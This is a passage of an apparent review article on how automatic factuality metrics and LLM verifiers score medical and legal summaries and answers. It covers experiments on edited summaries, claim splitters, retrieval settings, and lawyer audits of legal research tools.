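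For UniEval and MiniCheck, the inflated score is the mean of the scores for the false claim and the empty phrase. The empty phrase gets a nearly perfect score, which raises the mean without raising the false claim's own score. Scoring each sentence separately would therefore remove most of the problem for these two metrics. For SummaC-Conv and AlignScore, the combined score is well above the mean, so averaging can't be the whole explanation.

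Developers could inflate scores unintentionally. If one hospital's software ends every summary with "This summary is based on the patient's record" and another's doesn't, the first could score higher without being more accurate. Evaluators should probably remove such standard sentences before scoring.

*Core* (2024) reports that metrics which split a text into claims often give high scores to obvious or repetitive text, and that its claim filter reduces this problem.

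The opposite test is to add sentences that the source does not support, which should lower the score. In *Information Satisfaction*, Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026) added up to five sentences from other documents to scientific summaries, half of them from two biomedical collections. With Llama 3.3 70B checking the claims, FActScore fell as they added sentences (a correlation of −0.60), but the same model's direct rating of consistency did not reach their threshold of −0.4. When they switched to a judge with 7 billion parameters, a mostly different set of scores fell. Their correlations use average scores at each step, so they show the direction of a change but not its size. Even so, a direct rating of consistency should at least have fallen.

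### A judge that already knows the answer

GPT-4o-mini performed well, but it may judge a summary by what it learned in training instead of by the source. To test this, Ramprasad and Wallace used Wikipedia claims paired with false versions, where each false version had a source document rewritten to support it. With the ordinary documents, GPT-4o-mini rated an unsupported summary above a supported one in 0.2% of cases. With the rewritten documents, where the unsupported summary was true in the real world, it did so in 3.1% of cases, and the gap between its ratings of supported and unsupported summaries narrowed.

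An error rate of 3% is still low, but sources that conflict with general knowledge are common in medicine and law. A faithful summary of *Casey* states a rule that is no longer good law, and a patient's record may contain a dose that no textbook recommends. A judge that checks such details against general knowledge instead of the source would mark down faithful summaries. It might also pass a summary that replaced the unusual dose with the normal one, which could be worse, because the doctor may have had a reason for prescribing the unusual dose.

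### Edits to summaries of human rights judgments

Mujahid and colleagues applied the same approach to long documents, testing six metrics on human-written summaries of science fiction stories, computer science papers and judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. The 351 legal summaries average about four sentences each, and the judgments average nearly 11,000 tokens. GPT-4o edited each summary in seven ways. Five of the metrics processed the judgments through the retrieval method described earlier, while a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck could process the whole document.

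The table gives the average scores on the legal summaries.

| Edit | BARTScore | MiniCheck | SummaC-Conv | SummaC-ZS | AlignScore | UniEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Synonyms | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Smaller vocabulary | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Paraphrase | 0.09 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
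| Simpler sentences | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Shorter text | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| Unrelated source sentence | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Equivalent negatives | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

MiniCheck was the most stable metric. Its average score moved by no more than 0.01 on the first five edits. When GPT-4o added an unrelated sentence from the judgment, MiniCheck's average fell, while every other metric's score rose.

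Synonyms alone cut BARTScore's average by more than half, as expected from how it treats unusual words. The absolute drop looks small because BARTScore's scores are so low that they can't fall far.

When GPT-4o paraphrased the summaries, their AlignScore fell by 0.14 and their SummaC-Conv score fell by 0.12. Deroy and colleagues tested 19 combinations of model and prompt on UK judgments, and the best and worst were also 0.12 apart on SummaC. The two experiments used different courts and summaries, but a gap of that size between two models could come entirely from how closely each model's summaries follow the wording of the judgment.

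SummaC-ZS scores stayed fairly stable under paraphrasing but rose by 0.09 when GPT-4o simplified the sentences, probably because a short statement is easier than a long one with several parts to match with a single source sentence.

UniEval's average scores barely moved before the negatives, but gains on some summaries can cancel out losses on others in an average. By the size of the score changes, regardless of direction, UniEval was the third least stable metric on the legal summaries, after AlignScore and SummaC-ZS.

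The negatives had by far the largest effect. Mujahid and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the metrics, but their own check suggests that many of these edits changed the facts. They ran an NLI model on each edited sentence, with the original summary as evidence. It found contradictions in 56% of the legal sentences edited with negatives, compared with 0.1% to 3% for the other six edits.

Mujahid and colleagues say that a high rate is expected here and does not prove that the facts changed. But a logically equivalent negative shouldn't contradict the original, and at least some of GPT-4o's negatives were not equivalent. In the example they print, from the computer science set, GPT-4o changed a statement that certain programs learn from observations of fluid dynamics into a statement that they do not.

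The lower scores may therefore be correct. If MiniCheck gave zero to the 56% of sentences that the NLI model flagged and its usual 0.84 to the rest, its average would be 0.37, close to its actual average of 0.40. The same calculation for UniEval gives 0.36, compared with an actual 0.39. Alternatively, all three models may make the same mistakes on negatives. Only a person reading the edited summaries could settle this, and until then the row for negatives is weak evidence against any of the metrics.

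The check could also miss subtler changes in the other rows, because it counts only contradictions. In one legal example, a minister's decision is based on "a draft ministerial decision following the Board's proposal". GPT-4o simplified this to "a draft from the Board", which changes who wrote the draft. In a case about whether the decision was impartial, a lawyer might well call that an error.

### Scattered evidence and heavy paraphrase

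Mujahid and colleagues also varied how many neighbouring sentences from the judgment they gave each metric along with each retrieved sentence. AlignScore averaged 0.36 on the original legal summaries with no neighbouring sentences, 0.52 with one on each side, and 0.64 with two. MiniCheck rose from 0.47 to 0.60 in the same test, still well below the 0.84 it reached with the whole judgment. The other four metrics gained 0.03 or less.

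A wider window probably raises scores because legal reasoning often runs over several sentences. But the experiment can't show that the higher scores are more accurate. With more text, a metric is more likely to find something that resembles support, so scores for false claims might rise too, and the study had no human labels to check this. AlignScore results from studies with different windows can't be compared, since changing the window alone shifted the score by 0.28.

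Scores on the legal summaries also fell for claims that resembled many parts of the judgment. The researchers measured this by averaging the similarity between a claim's embedding and that of every sentence in the source. A claim that the applicant lacked procedural safeguards would probably rank high on this measure, because much of the judgment is about safeguards, while a claim that two board members were absent would rank lower. AlignScore and BARTScore dropped most on these general claims, and UniEval and MiniCheck dropped least. This is a problem in law because the holding is often a general claim. Many metrics showed the reverse pattern on the computer science papers, perhaps because several papers repeated the same point, so it could be found in more places.

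Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, found similar problems without editing any texts. They ran five checkers on 11 datasets in which people had labelled claims as supported or unsupported: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three versions of MiniCheck. All five tended to reject supported claims that shared few word pairs with the source and to accept unsupported claims that shared many. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the most overlap, a group that would include a sentence copied from the source with only the dose changed.

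One experiment tested the effect of distance by running the largest version of MiniCheck twice, once with the whole document and once with the document cut into 500-token chunks. On a set of Wikipedia claims, MiniCheck wrongly rejected 16% of supported claims when given the whole document and 36% when given the chunks. Verdicts were most likely to switch to "unsupported" when a claim's wording matched passages in different chunks. This is better evidence than a comparison of two metrics, because the model and the claims were the same both times.

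### Disagreement with people and between metrics

Two checkers can be about equally accurate and still flag different claims. GPT-4 Turbo and the largest MiniCheck had nearly the same balanced accuracy across Godbole and Jia's datasets. Godbole and Jia split one dataset into four and analysed 14 sets in total. On 5 of them, fewer than half of the claims flagged by either checker were flagged by both.

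Estimates of error rates differed even more. People judged 19% of the sentences in one system's dialogue summaries to be unsupported. GPT-4 Turbo flagged 6% and a smaller MiniCheck model flagged 31%, although the two had almost the same balanced accuracy on that dataset. People found at least one unsupported sentence in 49% of the summaries, compared with 19% for GPT-4 Turbo and 79% for MiniCheck. A hospital could therefore conclude that its software was fairly safe or nearly unusable, depending on which checker it used.

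A sample of labelled texts can correct much of this. Godbole and Jia chose a cut-off that made the estimated error rate for one system match the rate from human labels, then applied it to five other systems. On one set of answers, the average mistake in the estimated error rate fell from 14.4 percentage points to 3.4, and it also fell on the other three sets. Choosing the cut-off with the best balanced accuracy, the more common approach, made the estimates worse.

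*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared metrics on dialogue and question answering, using answers from 37 models and two older datasets with hallucination labels. Only the older datasets allow a comparison with the truth, and GPT-4o-mini agreed best with their labels on average. UniEval's consistency score had looked fairly stable on the edited legal summaries, apart from the negatives, but it did no better than chance on these datasets, so a metric can evidently be stable without being accurate.

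Most of the metrics also correlated weakly with one another, partly because they scored refusals differently. Google's Gemma models often declined to answer, which led to high scores from GPT-4o-mini and low scores from a metric that measures similarity to the source text. Neither is simply wrong, because they reflect different views on whether a refusal counts as a hallucination.

Gharsallah and colleagues changed the facts instead, to test whether scores fall as errors accumulate. They had an LLM write five versions of 100 answers to general questions, from fully correct to badly wrong. Ragas's factual correctness score, which splits both the answer and the reference into claims, ordered the versions almost perfectly (a Kendall correlation of −0.95, where −1 is ideal). Correlations for LLM judges that gave a single grade from 1 to 5 ranged from −0.70 to −0.86.

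This seems to conflict with Ramprasad and Wallace's results, where a judge did best, but the judges were different models and the coarse scale makes ties likely. The fairest comparison uses Llama 3.3 70B both as a judge, where it reached −0.86, and as the claim splitter for a separate NLI model, where it reached −0.94. So splitting claims probably helps a metric reflect the number of errors, while a direct judgment may be less affected by filler. Gharsallah and colleagues did not test filler, but they say a metric needs to pass both kinds of test.

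### What applies to medicine and law

The legal evidence comes from one court and one kind of summary, and none of these experiments has separate results for patient records. Ramprasad and Wallace included summaries of doctor–patient conversations in their test data but pooled them with other material. Cachola and colleagues combined their biomedical summaries with summaries of computer science and other papers. Godbole and Jia, Kulkarni and colleagues, and Gharsallah and colleagues used general text. But medical versions of the experiment are possible. *PlainQAFact* (2025), which presents a metric for plain-language summaries of biomedical research, used an LLM to make controlled changes to such summaries.

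Some of the findings should apply anyway. Averaging dilutes an error in a discharge summary just as it does in a news summary. The bias against paraphrase could be worse in medicine, because clinical notes are full of abbreviations that a readable summary has to reword. A metric based on shared words may score a summary that copies "SOB on exertion" higher than one that says the patient gets breathless when active.

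The size of these effects is less certain, because most of the models tested date from 2024 or earlier. A judge from late 2026 may be less sensitive to wording than GPT-4o-mini was.

Anyone who repeats the experiments on medical or legal text will also need an expert to check the edits. In medicine, "acute" usually means that a condition came on suddenly, so replacing it with "severe" changes the facts, and it would be correct for a metric's score to fall. A general reader might miss this and accept the two words as synonyms.

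## Experiments that change one part of the metric

Other experiments keep the text the same and change how the metric splits it into claims, searches for evidence or checks the claims. Any change in the score must then come from the metric. In the fullest medical example, the MedScore study, Huang and colleagues scored one set of medical answers with three splitting methods and five ways of checking the claims. The scores ranged from 32% to 96%.

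### Doctors' answers and lay answers

The main set, AskDocsAI, contains 300 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified doctors reply to patients. Llama 3.1 405B rewrote each doctor's reply in fuller, more sympathetic language, with instructions not to add a diagnosis or treatment. In one case, a massage therapist asks how long she will need to recover from surgery on cysts in her wrists. The doctor replies that most surgeons recommend waiting 4–8 weeks before returning to demanding physical work. The rewritten version gives the same advice but opens with "I spoke to your doctor".

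The second set, PUMA, has 10,067 answers to 3,195 health questions on Yahoo! Answers, where anyone could reply. These answers are shorter than the Reddit ones, often slangy, and sometimes only one word. Huang and colleagues developed MedScore on the Reddit answers alone, so PUMA tests whether it works on a different style of writing.

### Seven ways to get a claim wrong

Huang and colleagues sorted splitting errors into seven types. Two of the researchers then labelled the claims each method extracted from ten Reddit answers. The last three columns give the share of each method's claims with each fault, and a claim can have more than one fault.

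| Type | Example | FActScore | MedScore | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable | "I spoke with your doctor" | 37% | 9% | 4% |
| Invented | "You may have additional questions", from a sentence that begins "If you have questions" | 7% | 1% | 4% |
| Incomplete | "Individuals may still be able to conceive", from a sentence about people told they have low fertility | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Badly structured | "Keep the splint on", an instruction instead of a statement | 12% | 5% | 0% |
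| Context-dependent | "They won't be effective", where "they" are exercises named earlier | 24% | 3% | 0% |
| Redundant | "Quick weight loss is not healthy", next to "Quick weight loss is never healthy" | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Omitted | No claim at all from an answer that calls quick weight loss unhealthy | – | – | – |
| **Valid claims** | | **17%** | **74%** | **92%** |

Across the 300 answers, FActScore's method extracted an average of 28.6 claims per answer, MedScore's 11.9 and VeriScore's 3.9. VeriScore extracted no claims from 44 answers. In the ten labelled answers, VeriScore had the highest share of its claims judged valid, but MedScore extracted the most valid claims (64, compared with 36 for FActScore and 22 for VeriScore).

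Ten answers is a small sample, and the researchers labelled it themselves, using categories they had also written into MedScore's instructions. In their 2025 preprint, Huang and colleagues had labelled only three answers, with similar results (19%, 72% and 90% valid). The ranking is probably right, because the gap between 17% and 74% is large, but the exact percentages could easily change with more answers.

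Filtering the claims after splitting didn't help. The claim filter Core deleted a third of MedScore's claims, but the share of valid claims in the labelled sample fell slightly, from 74% to 70%. Careful splitting may work better. *VetScore* (2026), which presents a claim-level metric for veterinary answers, reports a manual check of 120 passages that found splitting problems in 11. Most of these problems were minor and had little effect on the combined score.

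### The same answers, from 32% to 96%

The table gives the average percentage of claims the verifier accepted per answer. "Memory" means the verifier had no documents. OpenBioLLM is an open model with extra medical training.

| Verifier and evidence | Reddit, FActScore | Reddit, MedScore | Reddit, VeriScore | PUMA, FActScore | PUMA, MedScore | PUMA, VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, memory | 32 | 77 | 82 | 35 | 79 | 78 |
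| OpenBioLLM, memory | 84 | 96 | 94 | 81 | 93 | 91 |
| Mistral Small 3, memory | 46 | 78 | 77 | 41 | 71 | 66 |
| Mistral Small 3, doctor's reply | 81 | 95 | 94 | – | – | – |
| Mistral Small 3, retrieved passages | 50 | 70 | 68 | 47 | 62 | 59 |

Invalid claims explain most of the low scores in the FActScore columns. Under the memory prompt, the verifier must answer "False" if it can't verify a claim, so "I spoke with your doctor" lowers the score of an answer even if its medical advice is sound. If GPT-4o accepted 96% of valid claims and 19% of invalid ones, the score with 17% of claims valid would be 0.17 × 0.96 + 0.83 × 0.19 = 0.32, as in the table. With 74% valid, it would be 0.76, close to MedScore's 0.77.

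A permissive verifier hides this problem. The same calculation for OpenBioLLM is consistent with the model accepting nearly all the valid claims and about 81% of the invalid ones. Its scores are therefore high regardless of the splitter's output, and they are a poor measure of the answers' factuality.

Huang and colleagues' test for choosing a verifier would not have revealed this. They split the doctors' original replies into claims, checked each claim against the reply it came from, and chose Mistral Small 3 because it accepted the most claims (99.35%). A program that accepted every claim would have scored 100%, so the test also needed some false claims.

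Changing the splitter's instructions can affect the score as much as changing the method. When GPT-4o-mini split the Reddit answers with only eight examples to follow, GPT-4o accepted 44% of the claims. With written instructions and no examples, it accepted 82%. Huang and colleagues rejected the second prompt, although it gave the highest score, because its claims often went beyond the source sentence. Their final prompt, which combines the instructions with ten examples, gives 77%. The version of MedScore in the preprint extracted 13.6 claims per answer and scored 70%, so two results labeled "MedScore" may not be comparable.

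### Missing claims and missing evidence

Huang and colleagues argue that VeriScore overestimates factuality because it extracts fewer claims, which makes the denominator smaller. But a smaller denominator raises the score only if the omitted claims would fail verification more often than the rest, as when a splitter omits the false claim about ibuprofen. VeriScore's score is higher than MedScore's in only one of the table's nine comparisons, so the evidence for a general overestimate is weak.

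How researchers treat answers without extracted claims can matter far more. VeriScore extracted no claims from 54% of the PUMA answers, and Huang and colleagues left such answers out of the averages. With retrieved passages, VeriScore's average on the remaining answers was 59%. Counting the excluded answers as 0 would lower this to about 28%, while counting them as fully supported, as Rehman and Yeh did, would raise it to about 81%.

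Missing evidence also lowers scores. Mistral Small 3 accepted 78% of the claims MedScore extracted from the Reddit answers when it judged them from memory, but 70% when it used retrieved passages. With passages, it rejected the advice to take 4–8 weeks off after wrist surgery, for example, because they contained no such general recommendation. In a run with five passages per claim, over 70% of the rejected claims lacked direct evidence in the passages. Increasing the passages from five to 25 per claim raised the score from 67% to 73%.

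Adding a much larger library lowered the score instead. With five passages per claim, the score was 70% when the program searched only textbooks and StatPearls, a medical reference work, and 67% when it also searched nearly 24 million PubMed passages. PubMed then supplied 91% of the retrieved passages, which probably displaced more direct statements from the smaller sources.

Retrieval raised the scores for FActScore's claims from 46% to 50% on Reddit and from 41% to 47% on PUMA. Vague claims are a likely reason, since Huang and colleagues found that an overly general claim can match many documents and pass even if it is false for the patient in question.

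No clinician labelled the individual claims in these answers as true or false, so the experiment can't show which score is most accurate. FActScore's 32% is almost certainly too low for rewritten doctors' replies, but a higher score isn't necessarily more accurate. The choice of metric can also change which set of answers looks more accurate. Checking MedScore's claims against GPT-4o's memory gave the lay answers a slightly higher score than the doctors' (79% and 77%), while checking them against retrieved passages gave the doctors' answers the higher score (70% and 62%).

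### A penalty for extracting nothing

Huang and colleagues used PUMA to test the splitters separately, because its annotators had already marked parts of each answer as a cause, suggestion, experience, question or piece of information. The test treated causes, suggestions and information as verifiable. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each extracted claim followed from one of the verifiable parts. An answer's "verifiable rate" was the share of its extracted claims that did, or −1 if the answer had a verifiable part but the splitter extracted nothing.

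| Splitting method | Verifiable rate | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| MedScore | 65.1% | 63.8% |
| VeriScore | 82.2% | 47.5% |

MedScore's first place depends on the size of the penalty. The two VeriScore figures imply that about 19% of the answers in the adjusted average received the −1. If they had received 0 instead, VeriScore would have scored 67% and MedScore 65%. Some penalty is reasonable, since a splitter shouldn't gain by skipping difficult answers, but nothing in the test justifies −1 in particular.

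The verifiable rate is also a lenient measure of quality. The claim "Using laxatives is mentioned as an option" counts as verifiable because it follows from one of the answers, even though it omits the writer's warning against using them.

### Do the changes help find real errors?

Two studies from September 2026 tested similar changes on medical answers that clinicians had labelled, so they could check whether a new setting found more errors. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used answers about mental health and prenatal care. Its lead author, Heyuan Huang, also led the MedScore study. Most of the paper's comparisons use a smaller set of answers that five clinicians had double-checked, and the published percentages correspond to 86 errors in that set.

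With GPT-5.4 as the verifier, changing only the search program raised the share of supported claims from 65% to 78%. A chatbot's score could therefore rise by 13 points without any change in its answers. The better search program helped GPT-5.4 find 22 of the 86 errors instead of 17, but that difference could be due to chance. Replacing the medical library with Google results reduced the number found to between 13 and 15.

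The choice of verifier had a larger effect. Gemma 3 found seven errors, GPT-5.4 found 22, and Mistral Small 3, the oldest and smallest of the six models tested, found 30. Huang, Dai and colleagues attribute Mistral's result mostly to lucky guesses, because an LLM judge rated only 64% of its written reasoning as fully correct, compared with 89% for GPT-5.4. But about 55% of Mistral's flags were right, close to GPT-5.4's 56%, so luck doesn't seem to fully explain the result. With more time to reason, GPT-5.4 used eight times as many tokens but found no more errors.

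These counts treat a claim as an error only if the evidence refutes it. Also flagging claims with missing or conflicting evidence raised the share of errors that GPT-5.4 found from 26% to 56%, but lowered the share of its flags that were right from 56% to 47%. On the full set of 540 answers, where errors are much rarer, the same rule found 45% of the errors. However, the reported F1 score implies that only about 3% of flags matched an error clinicians had marked. The clinicians may have missed some errors, but a hospital would struggle to use a checker with so many apparent false alarms.

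In *MedSNIP*, Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) combined six splitters with six verifiers on 276 medical answers. They measured F1 for false claims, which reflects how well a system finds false claims without flagging true ones. The average F1 varied by 0.113 between verifiers but only 0.019 between splitters. Checking identical text again changed F1 by 0.013, so the differences between splitters may be mostly noise.

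In the MedScore study, by contrast, changing the splitting method moved one score from 32% to 82%. Iqbal and colleagues gave all six splitting models the same instructions, while FActScore, MedScore and VeriScore define a claim very differently, so the instructions probably matter more than the model. The two studies also measure different things, so their results may not conflict. A splitter can change the average score a lot without changing how well the verifier finds false claims.

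*MedSNIP* also tests larger units called snippets, which keep related statements together, such as a laboratory value and its normal range. With GPT-5.4 as the verifier, F1 was 0.43 on snippets that people had grouped and 0.32 on atomic claims. Larger units also change the factuality score. If one of ten atomic claims is false, the score is 0.90, but if the same claims are grouped into five pairs, one pair fails and the score is 0.80.

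### What a published score has to state

A claim-level score needs a description of the splitter, the verifier, the evidence and the treatment of empty answers. For MedScore on the Reddit answers, a sufficient description might be:

- Score: 70% of claims supported, averaged over 300 answers.
- Splitter: GPT-4o-mini with the prompt published in July 2026, giving 11.9 claims per answer.
- Verifier: Mistral Small 3, with claims that lack evidence counted as false.
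- Evidence: ten passages per claim, which the MedCPT search program retrieved from PubMed, StatPearls and medical textbooks.
- Empty answers: none, though the average would have excluded any.

If a verifier can decline to judge a claim, evaluations should also include how often it does. In one of Iqbal and colleagues' tests, excluding low-confidence verdicts raised F1 from 0.50 to 0.55 but left 39% of the units without a verdict.

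None of these experiments used legal text, but the same details are needed for legal scores. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test based on Canadian case law, has a splitting prompt with settings for how finely to divide a sentence and how much of it to cover. In one of the prompt's examples, low coverage reduces "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic" to "Charles Babbage was a mathematician and philosopher." This removes both false details, "French" and "food critic," so a sentence with two errors would get a perfect score. In a summary of a judgment, the missing details could be the court and the date.

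Researchers who compare two chatbots can avoid most of these problems by using identical settings for both, but differences in style can still distort the result. FActScore's splitter would extract more unverifiable claims from a chatbot that opens with sympathy than from one that gives the same advice bluntly, so the sympathetic chatbot would probably score lower.

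## Legal authority, omissions and harm: what the scores leave out

Even when all its settings are reported, a claim-level score can leave out much of what a doctor or lawyer would check. The share of supported claims treats support from a blog post the same as support from a binding judgment if both are in the corpus. It does not fall when an answer or summary omits a needed warning, and it counts a wrong date the same as a wrong dose.

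### A real rule and the wrong deadline

*Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) illustrates the problem of authority with a question about a US court deadline. A user who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. The example answer is yes, with a citation to Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. That rule exists and gives 30 days in ordinary civil cases, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) gives this user 60 days because a federal agency is a party.

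Thirty days from 1 May ends on a Sunday, so the answer implies a deadline of Monday 1 June. The real deadline is 30 June. Someone who asked in mid-June might give up on an appeal they could still file. The opposite mistake would be worse, because a person who had lost to a private company and believed they had 60 days could lose the right to appeal.

A decompose-then-verify metric might split the answer into "Rule 4(a)(1)(A) gives 30 days" and "The user has 30 days to appeal". The claim about the rule is true for ordinary cases. The claim about the user is false, but a verifier could accept it if the search returned only paragraph (A), and the answer would then score 1.00.

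Taranukhin and Shwartz call the missing property legal warrant. It is a relation between a claim, an authority and a context, which includes the jurisdiction, the court, the date and the stage of the case. A claim has warrant only if its authority meets five conditions:

| Condition | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The authority exists. | An answer cites a paragraph of the bankruptcy rules that nobody wrote. |
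| It supports the claim. | An answer cites *Miranda* for the right to same-sex marriage. |
| It applies to this case. | An answer gives the 30-day rule to someone who lost to a federal agency. |
| It is current. | An answer treats *Casey* as good law. |
| It has the status that the answer gives it. | An answer presents a dissent as the court's ruling. |

Only "consequential" claims need this check. In a tool for the public, a claim is consequential if a reasonable user might act differently because of it. In a tool for lawyers, a claim is consequential if it would need an authority in a memo or brief. This rule would exclude most of the pleasantries that FActScore's splitter turns into claims.

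Annotators then give each claim one of seven labels instead of choosing between "supported" and "unsupported". The authority may support the claim directly, by inference or only in part. It may also contradict the claim, not address it, or fall outside the case's scope. The remaining label is for unsettled law. In the example, Rule 4(a)(1)(A) only partly supports the claim because it backs a narrower statement than the one in the answer.

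A separate label covers how the system responded. Depending on the question, a good response may answer, narrow the claim, ask for a missing fact, warn, decline or correct a false premise. "I cannot provide legal advice" contains no false claim, but it fails here because the system could have told the user about both deadlines.

### Eighteen answers written by hand

Taranukhin and Shwartz tried the labels on six prompts, including the one about the appeal. They wrote three answers to each prompt themselves: one that states a standard rule or accepts the user's premise, one that refuses or gives a general disclaimer, and one that says only what the law supports. The 18 answers contain 42 claim-authority pairs. The paper gives summary labels for each answer, and the totals are as follows.

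| Type of answer | No invented source | On topic | Sentence fully supported | Warranted | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rule or accepted premise | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Refusal or disclaimer | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Limited to what the law supports | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

All 18 answers pass the checks for relevance and invented sources, although five would mislead the user. This is partly because the researchers chose prompts that made the invented-source check easy to pass. Two of the five misleading answers pass that check because they cite no sources.

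The columns for sentence support and warrant are identical, so in these summary labels, a strict sentence-by-sentence check that rejected partial support would catch the same five answers as the warrant test. The two could still differ among the 42 pairs, or if an ordinary checker accepted sentences that the researchers labelled as partly supported. The response label adds more here, because the six refusals fail only on that label.

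The pilot can't show how often real systems make these errors, because the researchers wrote the prompts and answers themselves and didn't test any deployed model. They acknowledge this and propose a follow-up with 20 to 50 prompts, several public systems and two annotators per answer. They also concede that their case would be weaker if warrant labels rarely changed the results of existing metrics.

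### What LegalHalBench and CitaLaw measure

The two benchmarks closest to this proposal both use Chinese law. Hu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering*, introduced LegalHalBench, a set of 1,988 questions with reference statutes and answers. The civil questions come mainly from enquiries to a law firm and the criminal ones from court judgments. LegalHalBench has three scores:

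- The non-hallucinated statute rate is the share of quoted statutes whose name, number and text all match a real statute.
- Statute relevance is an LLM's rating, from 0 to 10, of how useful the quoted law is for the question.
- Legal claim truthfulness is GPT-4 Turbo's rating of how well the advice agrees with the reference statute. The judge uses a scale from 0 to 5, and the program doubles the result.

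| Model | Statutes correct | Relevance | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.8% | 6.4 | 8.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5.0% | 6.6 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | 7.0 | 9.3 |
| wisdomInterrogatory, a legal model | 18.1% | 5.4 | 8.5 |
| GLM4 9B after extra legal training | 38.4% | 7.0 | 9.1 |

GPT-4o mini quoted almost no statute correctly, yet its advice scored 8.9 out of 10 for truthfulness. This is partly because the judge gives 3 out of 5 to advice that the statute neither supports nor contradicts, so unsupported advice can score 6 out of 10. The statute rate is biased in the opposite direction, because its program looks for the real statute's wording in the model's version and would probably fail a sound paraphrase. GPT-4o scored 16% on this measure, but some of the other 84% may be paraphrases rather than inventions.

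The program agreed most closely with lawyers on the simplest check, whether a statute was hallucinated. On 100 samples, its verdict matched the majority of three lawyers 98% of the time. Its Spearman correlation with lawyers' ratings was 0.82 for relevance and 0.62 for truthfulness.

Taranukhin and Shwartz point out that the 30-day answer would do well on LegalHalBench's relevance score, since the rule it cites is about appeal deadlines. The truthfulness score might still reveal the error. If the reference statute were Rule 4(a)(1)(B), the judge should detect that it contradicts the advice. In such a benchmark, an expert has already decided which authority applies and put it in the reference. A law firm that scores answers to new questions has no such reference, so the warrant test would matter more there.

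*CitaLaw* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the law entails what the answer says. It contains 500 questions from the public and 500 from China's legal qualification exam, with a library of about 500,000 documents. For a question from the public, a program finds the sentence in the answer that most resembles the retrieved statute and attaches the statute to it. A legal LLM then estimates how far the statute entails that sentence. For exam questions, the program also attaches past cases and compares them with the answer on the circumstances, the illegal acts and the legal decision.

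For questions from the public, the statute score covers only one sentence per answer, the one most likely to match a statute. An answer with one supported sentence and nine unsupported ones could therefore score highly. The program can also attach a statute that the model never saw. Llama 3 8B scored 67.4 out of 100 on these questions without being given any statutes, and 86.7 when it wrote from retrieved ones. The lower score shows that some of its sentences resembled real law, but not that it cited the law correctly.

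The entailment ratings agreed reasonably well with those of human annotators (a kappa of 0.69). But CitaLaw doesn't fully separate sources by legal status. Its collection of "precedent cases" includes question-and-answer pairs, taken from the training data of legal LLMs, that no court would treat as precedent.

Citation scores for US legal analysis have similar limits. In *CLERC* (2024), GPT-4o had the best overall results on ROUGE, citation precision and citation recall, but it also produced the most false citations when given the full prompt. The paper says that even high citation scores don't imply a factual or sound analysis.

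### When lawyers read the answers

In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues audited three commercial legal research tools. They put 202 queries to the tools and graded every answer by hand instead of scoring it automatically. Eighty of the queries were general research questions, 70 depended on the jurisdiction or date, 22 contained a false premise and 30 asked for simple facts about cases.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length |
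|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | About 1 in 6 | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 1 in 3 | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | About 1 in 6 | 175 words |

The hallucination rates ranged from 17% to 33%. Many of the errors were claims that the cited authority did not support. An authority that had been overruled or came from the wrong court, statute or jurisdiction contributed to 38% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers, 34% of Ask Practical Law AI's and 23% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors were more common in Westlaw's hallucinated answers, contributing to 61% of them.

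One Lexis+ AI error would be particularly hard for a claim-level metric to detect. The answer cited *Byrd v. State* for the claim that a Missouri law made unauthorised camping on state land a misdemeanour, but the court struck down that law in the same case. A program that looked for the best-matching passage could find the judgment's description of the law and pass the claim.

Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations after writing the text and leaves out cases that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If they are right, a metric that checks only citations would skip the claims most likely to be false.

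The audit counts an answer as hallucinated if it contains a single error, so longer answers are more likely to be counted. Suppose two tools each get 2% of their claims wrong, but one makes ten claims per answer and the other makes 20. FActScore would give both 0.98, but about 18% of the first tool's answers would contain an error, compared with 33% of the second's. Length probably explains part of Westlaw's higher rate. If both tools made errors at the same rate per word, Lexis+ AI's 17% would correspond to about 26% at Westlaw's average length, still below the 33% the researchers found for Westlaw.

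Magesh and colleagues argue that AI tools shouldn't check themselves in an audit like theirs, because people need to read the sources to judge whether an answer follows legal authority. They did not test an automated judge, though Taranukhin and Shwartz cite the audit as showing that such judges share the failures they evaluate. The Polish exam is better evidence for that claim, since GPT-4o gave high marks to a draft that cited nonexistent articles.

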